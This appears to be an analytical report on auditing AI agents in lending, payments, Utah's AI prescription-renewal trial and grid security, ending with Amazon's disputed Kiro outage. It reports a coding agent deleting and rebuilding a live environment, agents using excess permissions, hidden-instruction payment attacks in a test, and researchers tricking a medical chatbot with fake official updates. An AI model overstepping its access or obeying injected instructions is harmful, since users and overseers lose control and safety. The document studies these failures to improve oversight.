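Guda and colleagues also provide a rare account of agents at work in a regulated lender, which they do not name. They deployed a system of AI agents to carry out "know your customer" checks, which verify an applicant's identity, for an American consumer credit product. Previously, staff and simple rules had handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days.

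In the new system, one agent coordinates others that verify identity documents, fetch data from a credit bureau, identify which bank-transfer policies apply and work out whether the applicant needs further checks. The coordinating agent then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person. About four in five cases finish on the same day without human review, and the rest take up to a week.

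Guda and colleagues derive five control rules from this work:

1. Every step in a case carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools that its role and task require.
3. Every step that depends on the lender's policy uses the version currently approved and in force.
4. The AI model never receives raw documents or personal details, only selected fields with the identifying information removed.
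5. The case number alone is enough to retrieve the whole basis of a decision, including the tools, the policy and the factors that counted.

Earlier research on agent security had mostly examined whether agents were authorised to do what they did. Guda and colleagues found that at the lender, being able to reconstruct a case afterwards mattered more. American credit law requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. Suppose the agents reject a plumber because one of them misread her address, but her letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The lender has broken the law even if every agent stayed within its permissions. It could find the mistake from a record of the factors behind her rejection, but not from a list of permissions.

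At first, the lender could not produce such a record. Its tools kept logs, but the entries had no case number, so nobody could reliably trace a rejection back to the documents and policies behind it. The developers had to change and retest every tool. Afterwards, the lender's internal auditors could use a case number to reconstruct the full chain of tool calls in any case, reading only that case's events however large the log became.

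The system runs an automatic check before it records a decision, and sends the case to a person if the evidence is incomplete. Guda and colleagues prove that the check passes a case exactly when all five rules hold. The proof assumes that no tool or model call bypasses the controlled route, that the permissions and policy labels are correct, and that nobody can alter the log undetected. An outside auditor would want to test those assumptions first. A decision can also be wrong even if its record is complete and accurate.

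Internal audit found the most serious failure, which the agents' monitoring had not detected. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a reviewer had to approve every new policy document before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept imposing the old check on people who no longer needed it, even though the approval step was working as designed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending the affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

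Access reviews at the lender also found that agents were using accounts with far more permissions than their tasks required. The reviewers counted this excess access as a control failure whether or not an agent had misused it.

These findings support internal audit, because the lender's own auditors could compare the agents' behaviour with a policy change that an outsider might not have heard about. But all the evidence about the live system comes from the people who deployed it. Their willingness to report failures makes their account more credible. Outsiders still cannot check the four-in-five figure or find out how many customers the outdated policy affected, because the lender's operating and audit records are confidential. Guda and colleagues have published software that implements their rules, but it runs on invented data and produced none of the results from the lender.

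An auditor could easily miss one of those failures. About one in nine applicants could not use the automated system because it required a working phone number and a working email address, and they had only one. The developers considered an alternative route for these people but decided it would cost too much. Since the applicants never entered the system, an auditor who began with its case numbers would not find them. The auditor would have to compare the cases with a separate count of everyone who tried to apply.

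### Letting the agent propose but not pay

The lending system records which permissions and policies the agents used. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, concentrate on the moment when a proposal becomes a payment. In their design, the AI model can suggest a transaction but never has the power to carry it out. For the £18,400 payment to the timber merchant, it would work like this:

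1. The agent fills in a structured proposal with the payer, payee, amount, payment route and the mandate it is acting under.
2. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the agent's registered identity, the mandate, the current policy, the limits and any approval that the payment needs. It either refuses, with a reason code, or issues a signed token.
3. The token contains a fingerprint of that exact proposal, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
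4. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, matches the proposal, has not expired and has not been used. It then sends the money and marks the number as used.

If someone changes the payee's account after step 2, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails. The system saves the agent's stated reason for the payment, but that reason cannot get the payment approved. If the checking program is unavailable, no payment goes out unless the firm has already set up a manual route. The design resembles Rhodes and Kang's gateway, but it also marks a payment incomplete until there is evidence that the goods or services arrived.

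Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 invented cases from corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Eight were valid transactions, 36 were attacks and four were payments for services that never arrived. The attacks included excessive amounts, missing approvals, hidden instructions, changed recipients and attempts to use a token twice. Gong and colleagues also ran the cases through two simpler set-ups, one in which the agent acted directly and one in which its own workflow checked the transactions.

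| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, out of 36 | Valid transactions accepted, out of 8 | Decisions that a replay could reconstruct, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent's own workflow checks the transaction | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Separate program checks it and issues a token | 0 | 8 | 48 |

The workflow checks caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals, but missed outdated policies, hidden instructions, repeated use and changes made after the check. The two simpler set-ups also marked all four undelivered services as complete, while the separate program left all four open.

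In the replay test, a program recomputed each decision from the saved proposal, mandate, policy version and other inputs. The new design had saved enough to do this in all 48 cases, and the other two designs in none. Replaying the decision avoids much of the difficulty of re-running an agent on a rented AI model, because the auditor only needs to repeat the fixed rules that allowed or refused the payment. These rules always give the same result for the same inputs.

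The perfect scores show that the mechanism can work as described, but not how often it would fail in a bank. The test did not use a live AI model, and Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks, the new design and both set-ups they compared it with. They acknowledge that a score of zero is expected when a mechanism is mandatory and the test cases target it directly. They did not test stolen keys, collusion or a compromised checking program.

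A successful replay also proves only that the decision followed the saved policy, not that the policy was sensible or that no payment went out by another route. If every payment passed through the checking program, an auditor could test all of them instead of a sample, but would first have to confirm this by comparing the program's records with the payments that left the bank. The bookkeeper's approvals in March would also pass a replay, because the token would match the payment and her approval would be genuine, even though her phone had hidden the account number. According to Gong and colleagues, only human judgement can settle whether an approver understood a decision.

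A control like this might have stopped Knight's router. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If each customer order had permitted the router to trade a fixed number of shares once, that permission would have expired when the order was complete. The comparison would have had to run outside the router, where outdated code on the eighth server could not bypass it.

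### Finance and the four questions

Financial harm can be enormous and very fast, as it was at Knight, but much of it is money that someone can in principle repay. Knight bore most of its own loss, although investors who traded at distorted prices had no say. Greenberg Traurig says that under the OCC's framework, examiners may look more closely at payment agents because their failures have greater consequences. Gong and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat a valid but mistaken instruction before anyone has time to review it. In lending, the harm is smaller for each person but easier to overlook. An applicant who gets a plausible rejection letter may never suspect that the loan was refused because of a misread address.

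Finance has an advantage in audits because outside parties also keep records of a firm's transactions. Trading venues reported the results of Knight's orders back to the firm, so records of the four million trades existed outside it, and each trade had a counterparty. A bank payment also leaves records at the payee's bank and with any payment network that carried it. An auditor who gets these records directly from those parties can find payments missing from the bank's log without a witnessed log or any other cryptography.

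Gong and colleagues tested what such records can show by examining 1,700 transactions on Base, a public blockchain, linked to a system for automated payments between machines. They identified 1,193 as likely payments of that kind, with a median value of ten cents. Anyone could verify the payer's and payee's addresses, the amount, the time limits and the settlement. The blockchain did not show who had authorised the payment, which policy applied, whether the payer received the service or whether an AI agent was involved.

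Conventional records have the same limits. No exchange had Knight's 97 emails, and no payee's bank has a record of how long the bookkeeper looked at her phone. Lending is harder to check than payments because a refusal moves no money. The credit bureau can confirm that the lender asked for a report, and the applicant has the refusal letter, but only the lender knows which factors led to the refusal. Outside records are therefore strong evidence of what an agent paid or traded, but weak evidence of why it did so or what it refused.

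Supervisors have wide rights to inspect. The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the state agencies examine banks routinely, and the SEC could examine Knight's written description of its controls. Examiners keep this right even though the OCC's framework is not binding. Private auditors have no comparable right. Knight's consultant could see the firm's files because an SEC settlement required it, but an auditor whom a bank hires in ordinary circumstances sees only what the contract allows. The simplest way to give an auditor secure access in finance may therefore be for a supervisor to require the audit and receive the report directly.

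It is harder to establish how much agents already do without approval. The best figure is the lending study's four in five cases, from a single unnamed lender. Reuters describes banks as competing to adopt agents, and quotes a cybersecurity specialist at the accounting firm Grant Thornton who thinks adoption often outpaces the controls. Examiners were still asking in October whether people remain involved in key decisions, which suggests that even supervisors don't fully know. But financial firms were letting software act without approval long before they had AI agents. Knight's software made four million trades at almost 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one.

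## Healthcare: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In December 2025, Utah began a trial of an AI system that makes decisions about renewing prescriptions, built by the New York company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in these decisions. Mistaken renewals are harder to notice than payments that a bank's agent sends to the wrong account, where somebody usually notices the missing money. If an AI system renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking, the pharmacy's records look normal, and any harm may take months to appear.

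Doctronic's doctors had to check each of the first renewals before it reached a pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) reported at the time that no doctor was required. The plan was to reduce these checks in stages.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, describes how he can renew his prescription through an AI system. He proves his identity online and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle. The system compares the label with his record at Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in his health. If his answers fit its guidelines,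 it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The fee was $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma. The system cannot start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

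The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin and several statins, although the same memorandum explains that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins. The memorandum also proposes requiring current laboratory results to renew apixaban, a blood thinner that was on the list from the start.

Doctors review the system's work in three phases:

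- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts of these phases differ. Becker's reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean many more early reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the parties may have changed it. An auditor would have to establish which version was in force before checking whether Doctronic followed it.

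The agreement also sets no minimum scores that the system must reach before moving to the next phase. It names only the benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, promises that the system must show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase. Without minimum scores, an auditor could report the results but not whether the system had passed.

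### Two measures of agreement with doctors

Doctronic's best-known figure, 99.2%, comes from a study that its two founders co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 496 of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The gap between the two percentages suggests that plans could count as matching without being very specific. The study did not test prescription renewals, which depend on whether a long-running treatment is still safe rather than on how to treat a new complaint.

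A spokesperson for the state's commerce department soon cited the figure without this context, saying that Doctronic's data showed its AI's prescription recommendations matching those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The department was using a result from one task as evidence about another. The company had not hidden anything, and the agreement that department officials signed in October describes the study correctly.

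In the trial's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare reports that one or the other approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

At these percentages, the AI recommends about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and the first doctor accepts about 655 of them. A second doctor reviews the other 65 and accepts about 43, leaving 22 that neither doctor accepted. Because the second doctor sees only the disputed cases, a second opinion can only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed some of the 655, they might have found renewals that the first doctor should have stopped.

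The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the man with high blood pressure had developed kidney trouble and didn't mention it, the AI and the doctor would both see a record with nothing wrong in it, and they would agree. This is a common-cause failure, because the doctor's check depends on the same interview as the AI's decision. In a letter about the trial, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

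Even so, the results are better evidence than the 99.2%. The doctors asked for more information in 9% of the renewals they saw, so they were evidently not approving everything, unlike the bookkeeper at the hypothetical bank. They also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomes such caution and says it is not rushing to reduce it.

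Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the 91% figure would then apply to an earlier version. Under the agreement, the company is expected to update the system regularly but does not have to repeat the first phase after an update. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raised a similar concern in a commentary cited by TechTarget, writing that a vendor may be able to change a system significantly once it is in use, without the scrutiny it faced at the start. The state has since put her on its healthcare AI advisory group.

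### How much do ordinary renewals rely on?

The state's memorandum compares pharmacy data from Surescripts, which shows which drugs a patient has collected, with a full health record, which may also contain laboratory results, new diagnoses, drug reactions and notes from a hospital stay. If a specialist told a patient last month to stop a drug, the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data.

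The memorandum defends the trial by arguing that many ordinary renewals rest on no more information than this. Clinics often work through refill requests in a queue, with limited review of each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a full record would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at 22% of adults in Utah. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

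This argument is fair, since it would be odd to hold the AI to a standard that most clinics fail. But the memorandum also concedes that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which the trial covers. As a compromise, it recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video consultation, and record the reasons of those who decline. For some riskier drugs, it also proposes asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill and taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better use of health records and the removal of one drug among later improvements.

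### What Utah can see for itself

Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, how often the doctor and the AI agreed, and what patients complained about. Each report also includes excerpts from a random sample of cases, with personal details removed. The company must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A final report is due within 30 days of the trial's end.

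About three months into the trial, the state had received two of these reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

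All of this is useful, but Doctronic counts the cases, draws the sample, employs the reviewers and rates the disagreements. The state has one source of information that doesn't depend on the company, which is complaints that patients make directly to the AI office. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain, but they will do so only if they suspect that something went wrong.

The state can also read what Doctronic publishes. At the launch, the company had malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, held the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. But its terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum proposed deleting that clause and exempting renewals in the trial from the cap. According to the later slides, updated terms clarify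 liability. Anyone could have found the contradiction without access to a private system, but the memorandum came five months after the trial began.

The trial's records also have a more basic weakness, because the agreement exempts the AI system from Utah's normal requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision and make the log available for review. But the agreement does not require an outside witness for the log, so the log would probably get grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. If patients had their own copies of the AI's questions and the answers they gave, an auditor could compare them with the company's version.

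| Question | The state's main source | Who else has relevant records |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs did patients receive? | Doctronic's monthly reports | Pharmacies and insurers |
| Did a doctor review the renewal before it went out? | Doctronic's reports | The pharmacy, but only for when the prescription arrived |
| Did the AI ask about side effects? | Excerpts that Doctronic supplies | The patient, if they saved the conversation |
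| Was the renewal medically sound? | Doctronic's own doctors | The patient's regular doctor, if they have one |
| Did it harm anyone? | Doctronic's reports and patients' complaints | Hospitals, insurers and the patient's family |

The state has recognised part of the problem. According to its slides for the medical board, it had started an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the reported data. Their value will depend on what the evaluators can choose for themselves. If they check only that Doctronic added up its own figures correctly, they will miss whatever the company missed. A better test would start with pharmacies' lists of AI-marked prescriptions, to see whether Doctronic had reported them all. The evaluators could then draw their own sample, including renewals on which everyone had agreed, and give the cases to doctors who don't work for Doctronic and don't know what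 the AI decided. They could also test the company's reviewers with planted cases that a careful doctor should refuse.

### Harm that appears late

Pharmacy and insurance records could confirm almost everything about what patients received, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a renewal did harm. For example, the AI might renew the blood thinner apixaban for 90 days for a woman who has recently started taking ibuprofen for her back, which raises her risk of bleeding. If she is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer ten weeks later, the hospital will know which drugs she takes but probably not that an AI renewed one of them, so it will have no reason to tell Doctronic or the state. Even a full investigation might not establish the cause, because some patients on blood thinners bleed despite proper care.

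The only way to solve this problem is to compare groups of patients, and the trial is currently too small for that. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm among 250 patients with one renewal each (0.999^250 is about 0.78). More common problems are also hard to detect. If 2% of patients on a drug normally had a serious complication within a year, and AI renewals raised this to 3%, a study would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

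A fair comparison would also have to account for differences between patients who renew prescriptions on a website and those who visit a clinic. The website's users may be younger or healthier, or they may have been avoiding doctors. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that it does not know how they differ. Random assignment would solve this problem, as it did in Gujarat, although patients who wanted a quick renewal might not accept being sent to a clinic.

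The absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. Harm can go unnoticed, as the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal did, though the lack of reports doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding harm. According to Becker's, Oskowitz told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no trial of this size could establish.

### An outside security test

In March 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a London security company that grew out of Lancaster University, published a critical report on Doctronic's chatbot. The report found flaws in a product made by Utah's chosen partner, according to MedCity News (2026). The researchers fed the chatbot false information disguised as official updates and got it to accept false medical claims, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The researchers argued that weaknesses in the underlying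 system could still pose risks if its guardrails failed.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, replied that the company took security research seriously, welcomed responsible disclosure and did its own adversarial testing. The state concluded that the trial's guardrails made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

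Both parts of the state's answer are reasonable, but the first doesn't fully address the concern, which was about people who try to deceive the system. Typical users don't do that. The trial's limits probably protect patients more than the AI's judgement does. A person who fooled the chatbot would still need a verified identity and an existing prescription for a drug on the list, and in the first phase would also need a doctor's approval. An auditor could test these ordinary controls one by one, ideally before the doctor's review is moved later or dropped.

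The state learned of the weaknesses because outsiders looked for them. The agreement requires reasonable protection against data leaks and regular updates to the company's security, but not adversarial testing by outsiders.

### Who can stop the trial

The AI office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If the office ends it, Doctronic loses its protection from the laws that the state agreed not to enforce, including the ban on practising without a licence. This is a strong power, and the office can use it without proving that anyone was harmed. But the office will use it only if it learns of a problem, and it depends mainly on Doctronic for that information.

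The state's doctors have less say. The agreement included a promise to share benchmark results with the medical board, but the board's head told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the trial from the news (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that the board's role is advisory. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and invited it to look at the trial's data.

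The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could in principle intervene. Some experts believe that Doctronic's system falls under its authority, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to act, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. For now, one small state office both sponsors the experiment and is its main supervisor. The office says that it has no interest in any company's success, and there is no sign that it does. But lawmakers created the office to try out AI, so it may find it harder than an outsider would to declare its first medical trial a failure.

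Seven months into the partnership, the trial was still in its first phase. The agreement's original term ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

### More trials, with outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more medical trials, including one of a second system for renewing prescriptions. That system, from August AI, will also check for drug interactions and signs that a patient may be suicidal, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). At first, licensed prescribers will review its refills before patients get them. In later phases, they will review them only afterwards. The other two trials cover acne prescriptions and exercise plans for pelvic-floor conditions.

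The state also signed agreements with two large hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. The agreements cover data privacy and AI governance, and let the hospitals test tools and report their findings. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the programme. This is a clear improvement on the first trial, which began without one. But the hospitals deploy the tools, so their findings are still reports on their own work. The evaluators would add most if they tested the controls at the hospitals, for example by entering an invented patient whose case the system should pass to a doctor.

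Evaluators may soon have much more work, as the state's slides include a request for the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. The state also suggests several possible long-term models for regulating medical AI, one of which resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise it for as long as it was in use. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing AI systems that work like clinicians. A licence would provide the pass mark that Doctronic's agreement lacks, but audits would still be needed because the system could change after passing.

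### Where healthcare stands on the four questions

A bad renewal can do more harm than almost anything a payment agent does, because nobody can reverse a stroke or a fatal bleed. Doctronic's trial reduces this risk by excluding the most dangerous drugs and limiting each renewal to 90 days. Refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt patients, so an audit that checked only for wrongful approvals would push the company towards turning them away.

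There are many outside records of what patients received, but few of anything else. A pharmacy can prove that a patient collected her apixaban, but not that the AI asked her about ibuprofen. Privacy law also makes medical records harder to obtain than a supplier's invoices, and an auditor would have to link records from several organisations to follow one patient.

Inspection rights are weaker than in banking. The AI office can demand information and cancel the trial, but the agreement gives it no express right to enter Doctronic's premises or test its systems directly. The office could probably obtain such a right, since it can prescribe further safeguards and Doctronic cannot run the trial without the office's approval. A hospital or clinic that needs no waiver to deploy an AI system would not be under the same pressure to accept such inspections.

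During the trial's first seven months, a doctor approved every renewal before it went out, so the agents had little autonomy. The case for an outside audit is much stronger in the second phase, when patients may have taken the pills before any doctor looks at the decision. The evidence for allowing the second phase will come from the first, so the best time for outsiders to check that evidence is before the state decides.

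## Infrastructure: electricity security audits and a disputed cloud outage

Outside auditors already check how North American electricity companies protect the computers that run the grid, and companies that break the rules can face penalties. By contrast, Utah began its first prescription trial without outside evaluators, and American bank supervisors have given their examiners only non-binding guidance on agents. The electricity audits were not designed for AI agents, but an auditor of agents could copy much of how they work.

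### How an electricity audit works

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid, which serves nearly 400 million people. Its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover security, including access to control centres and changes to their computers. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, must approve the standards.

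Six regional organisations conduct the audits for NERC, each in its own part of the continent. An electricity company therefore can't choose a lenient auditor, as a factory in Gujarat could. Companies that direct the grid from control centres can expect an audit at least every three years. A template letter from MRO, the regional organisation for the Midwest, lists the audit's dates and its scope, which depends on a risk assessment. The stated aim is reasonable assurance that the company complies.

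NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes how auditors collect evidence in two rounds. In the first, the company sends its written procedures and fills in inventories that include its control centres, computers, staff, removable storage devices and security incidents. The auditors choose items and dates from these inventories and request detailed evidence for them in the second round. If they name no dates, the evidence must cover the whole monitoring period.

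Companies know in advance that an audit is coming, but they can't pass just by fixing problems beforehand, because they must be able to demonstrate compliance for the entire audit period. NERC once proposed focusing evidence requirements more on the previous three years, but FERC rejected this, according to a NERC filing. The audit therefore tests whether controls operated, as well as whether the company had good ones on paper.

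NERC must also audit the auditors, the six regional organisations. When it proposed replacing those audits with another programme, FERC refused in its *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) and set a deadline of June 2023 for reports on all six. *CIP Compliance Monitoring Updates* records that FERC has also audited several companies itself, with staff from NERC and the regional organisations taking part. These checks serve much the same purpose as Gujarat's backchecks.

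Penalties can reach millions of dollars. RTO Insider reports that FERC let stand a $2.2 million penalty that WECC, the western regional organisation, had set for the Californian utility PG&E. The case involved NERC's reliability standards, which cover grid planning and operation as well as security.

### One change to a control-room computer

Suppose a grid company has 200 computers in its main control centre. On 14 March, an engineer updates the software on one that displays the flow of power on each line. Following the company's procedure, the engineer first describes the change in a written request, tries it on a spare computer and gets a supervisor's approval. The engineer then installs the update and records the computer's new configuration.

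At the next audit, the company lists all 200 computers in its inventory, with each one's type, network address and importance to the grid. The auditors pick 25 of them and several dates, including 14 March. For each change, they ask for the request, the test result, the approval and the configuration before and after. If the engineer installed the update at 2 p.m. but the supervisor didn't approve it until 3 p.m., the company broke its own procedure.

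A sample can miss a rare failure. If three of the 200 computers had an unapproved change, a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 67% of the time. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the riskiest computers, and NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) provides guidance on sampling. But no sample will include a computer that the company left out of its inventory. To find one, auditors would need another source, such as a network scan.

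The guide lists letterhead, structure, approvals and change history as signs of good evidence. These help an auditor tell a company's official procedure from a draft, but an insider could reproduce them all. The company uploads its evidence to a secure store, which protects it only after the upload, so without an outside witness the approval log would get only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. NERC's audits are therefore stronger on the independence of the auditor than on the integrity of the records.

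### The same change with an agent in the engineer's place

If the company gives the engineer's job to an AI agent, the agent reads the supplier's instructions, writes the request, runs the test, asks the supervisor for approval and then installs the update. Some of the old evidence still works, but some depended on having a person to identify, train and question.

| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence with an engineer | What changes with an agent |
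|---|---|---|
| Did the supervisor approve the change first? | The times of the approval and the installation | The same evidence works, if the approval covers the exact change that the agent installed |
| What changed on the computer? | The configuration before and after | The same evidence works |
| Who made the change? | The login on the computer | The agent needs its own login, or the record will point to an engineer |
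| Was whoever made it fit to do so? | Training and access records | The auditor needs the model version, instructions and permissions in force that day, and test results for that version |
| Why did they make it this way? | The request and an interview | The auditor needs the material that the agent read, because its later explanation may be wrong |
| Did they change anything else? | Login records and other computers' configurations | The same evidence works, but the auditor also needs a complete record of the agent's tool calls |

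Because the agent works quickly, it could put a faulty update on all 200 computers overnight, after one approval that the supervisor thought covered a single machine. An auditor would probably find this fault, because every computer in the sample would have it. A mistake that the agent makes only when two alarms arrive together would be much harder to find. The auditor could also run a simple program that compares approvals with configurations on all 200 computers. This would catch unapproved changes, but not approved changes that were a bad idea.

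The January 2026 version of the evidence tool has inventories for people and for computers, but none for AI agents. An agent might appear in the computer inventory through the server that runs it. If it runs on a developer's machines and uses an engineer's account, the auditors might not learn that it exists.

### NERC's position on AI

NERC's most visible work on AI in 2026 is about the electricity that AI uses. On 4 May, it issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing sites, after seeing their demand drop or swing within seconds. A draft from NERC (2026) gave grid companies until 3 August to answer 29 multiple-choice questions and one open question, and did not require them to submit data. The *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional organisations, says NERC is also developing new standards for these large users.

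NERC's position on AI in control rooms is mostly implicit. Its security standards apply to an agent's computers and accounts much as they would to any others. This makes some sense, since a rule that every change needs approval should apply whether a person or an agent makes the change. But it leaves each company to fill the gaps shown in the table.

New standards for agents could take about a decade. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards that let companies use virtual computers, which are simulated in software and can share one physical machine. The drafting project began in 2016, and if rules for agents took as long, they would arrive in the mid-2030s. NERC could add an inventory of agents to its evidence tool much sooner, because the tool only collects information and doesn't change what companies must do.

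### Amazon's December outage

AI agents already change running systems in cloud computing. In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, could not use a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused the outage, but Amazon denied that the agent was the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four unnamed people. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, change a system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need approval from a second person, which AWS would normally require. Employees also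 described another incident, involving a different Amazon AI tool. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, could have caused the same problem with any software tool or by hand. Amazon also said the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

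Both sides accept that there was an interruption in December, that an AI tool was involved and that somebody had too much access. The permissions may have made it possible to delete the environment, but the deletion happened because the agent chose it. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have looked for a smaller repair first.

After the interruption, AWS required a second person to review access to its live systems. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with blaming user error. That inference seems weak, because adding a second reviewer is an obvious response whether the mistake was an engineer's or an agent's.

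The accounts conflict more directly over the second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But an AWS spokesperson wrote in a statement to The Decoder that the company had added safeguards "following these events", in the plural. Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so it may be disputing the word "affected" rather than the claim that something went wrong.

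### What would settle the dispute

Amazon's statement about Kiro's default setting leaves at least three possibilities. The engineer may have approved Kiro's request to delete the environment, perhaps without reading it. Someone may have changed the setting so that Kiro didn't have to ask. Or Kiro may have acted without asking even though the setting required it to ask. Amazon could describe the first two as user error, but only the third would mean that the authorisation control had failed. The Financial Times' source said that engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which fits the second possibility best but doesn't prove it.

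To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need several records:

- the full record of the Kiro session, including the engineer's instructions, Kiro's proposals, any requests for authorisation and the settings in force
- the history of the role's permissions, to see who widened them, when, and who else could use them
- AWS's approval rules in December, and a sample of other changes to see whether engineers followed them
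- every dated version of AWS's internal report on the interruption
- the number of serious mistakes per thousand changes that engineers made with and without AI tools, for similar work

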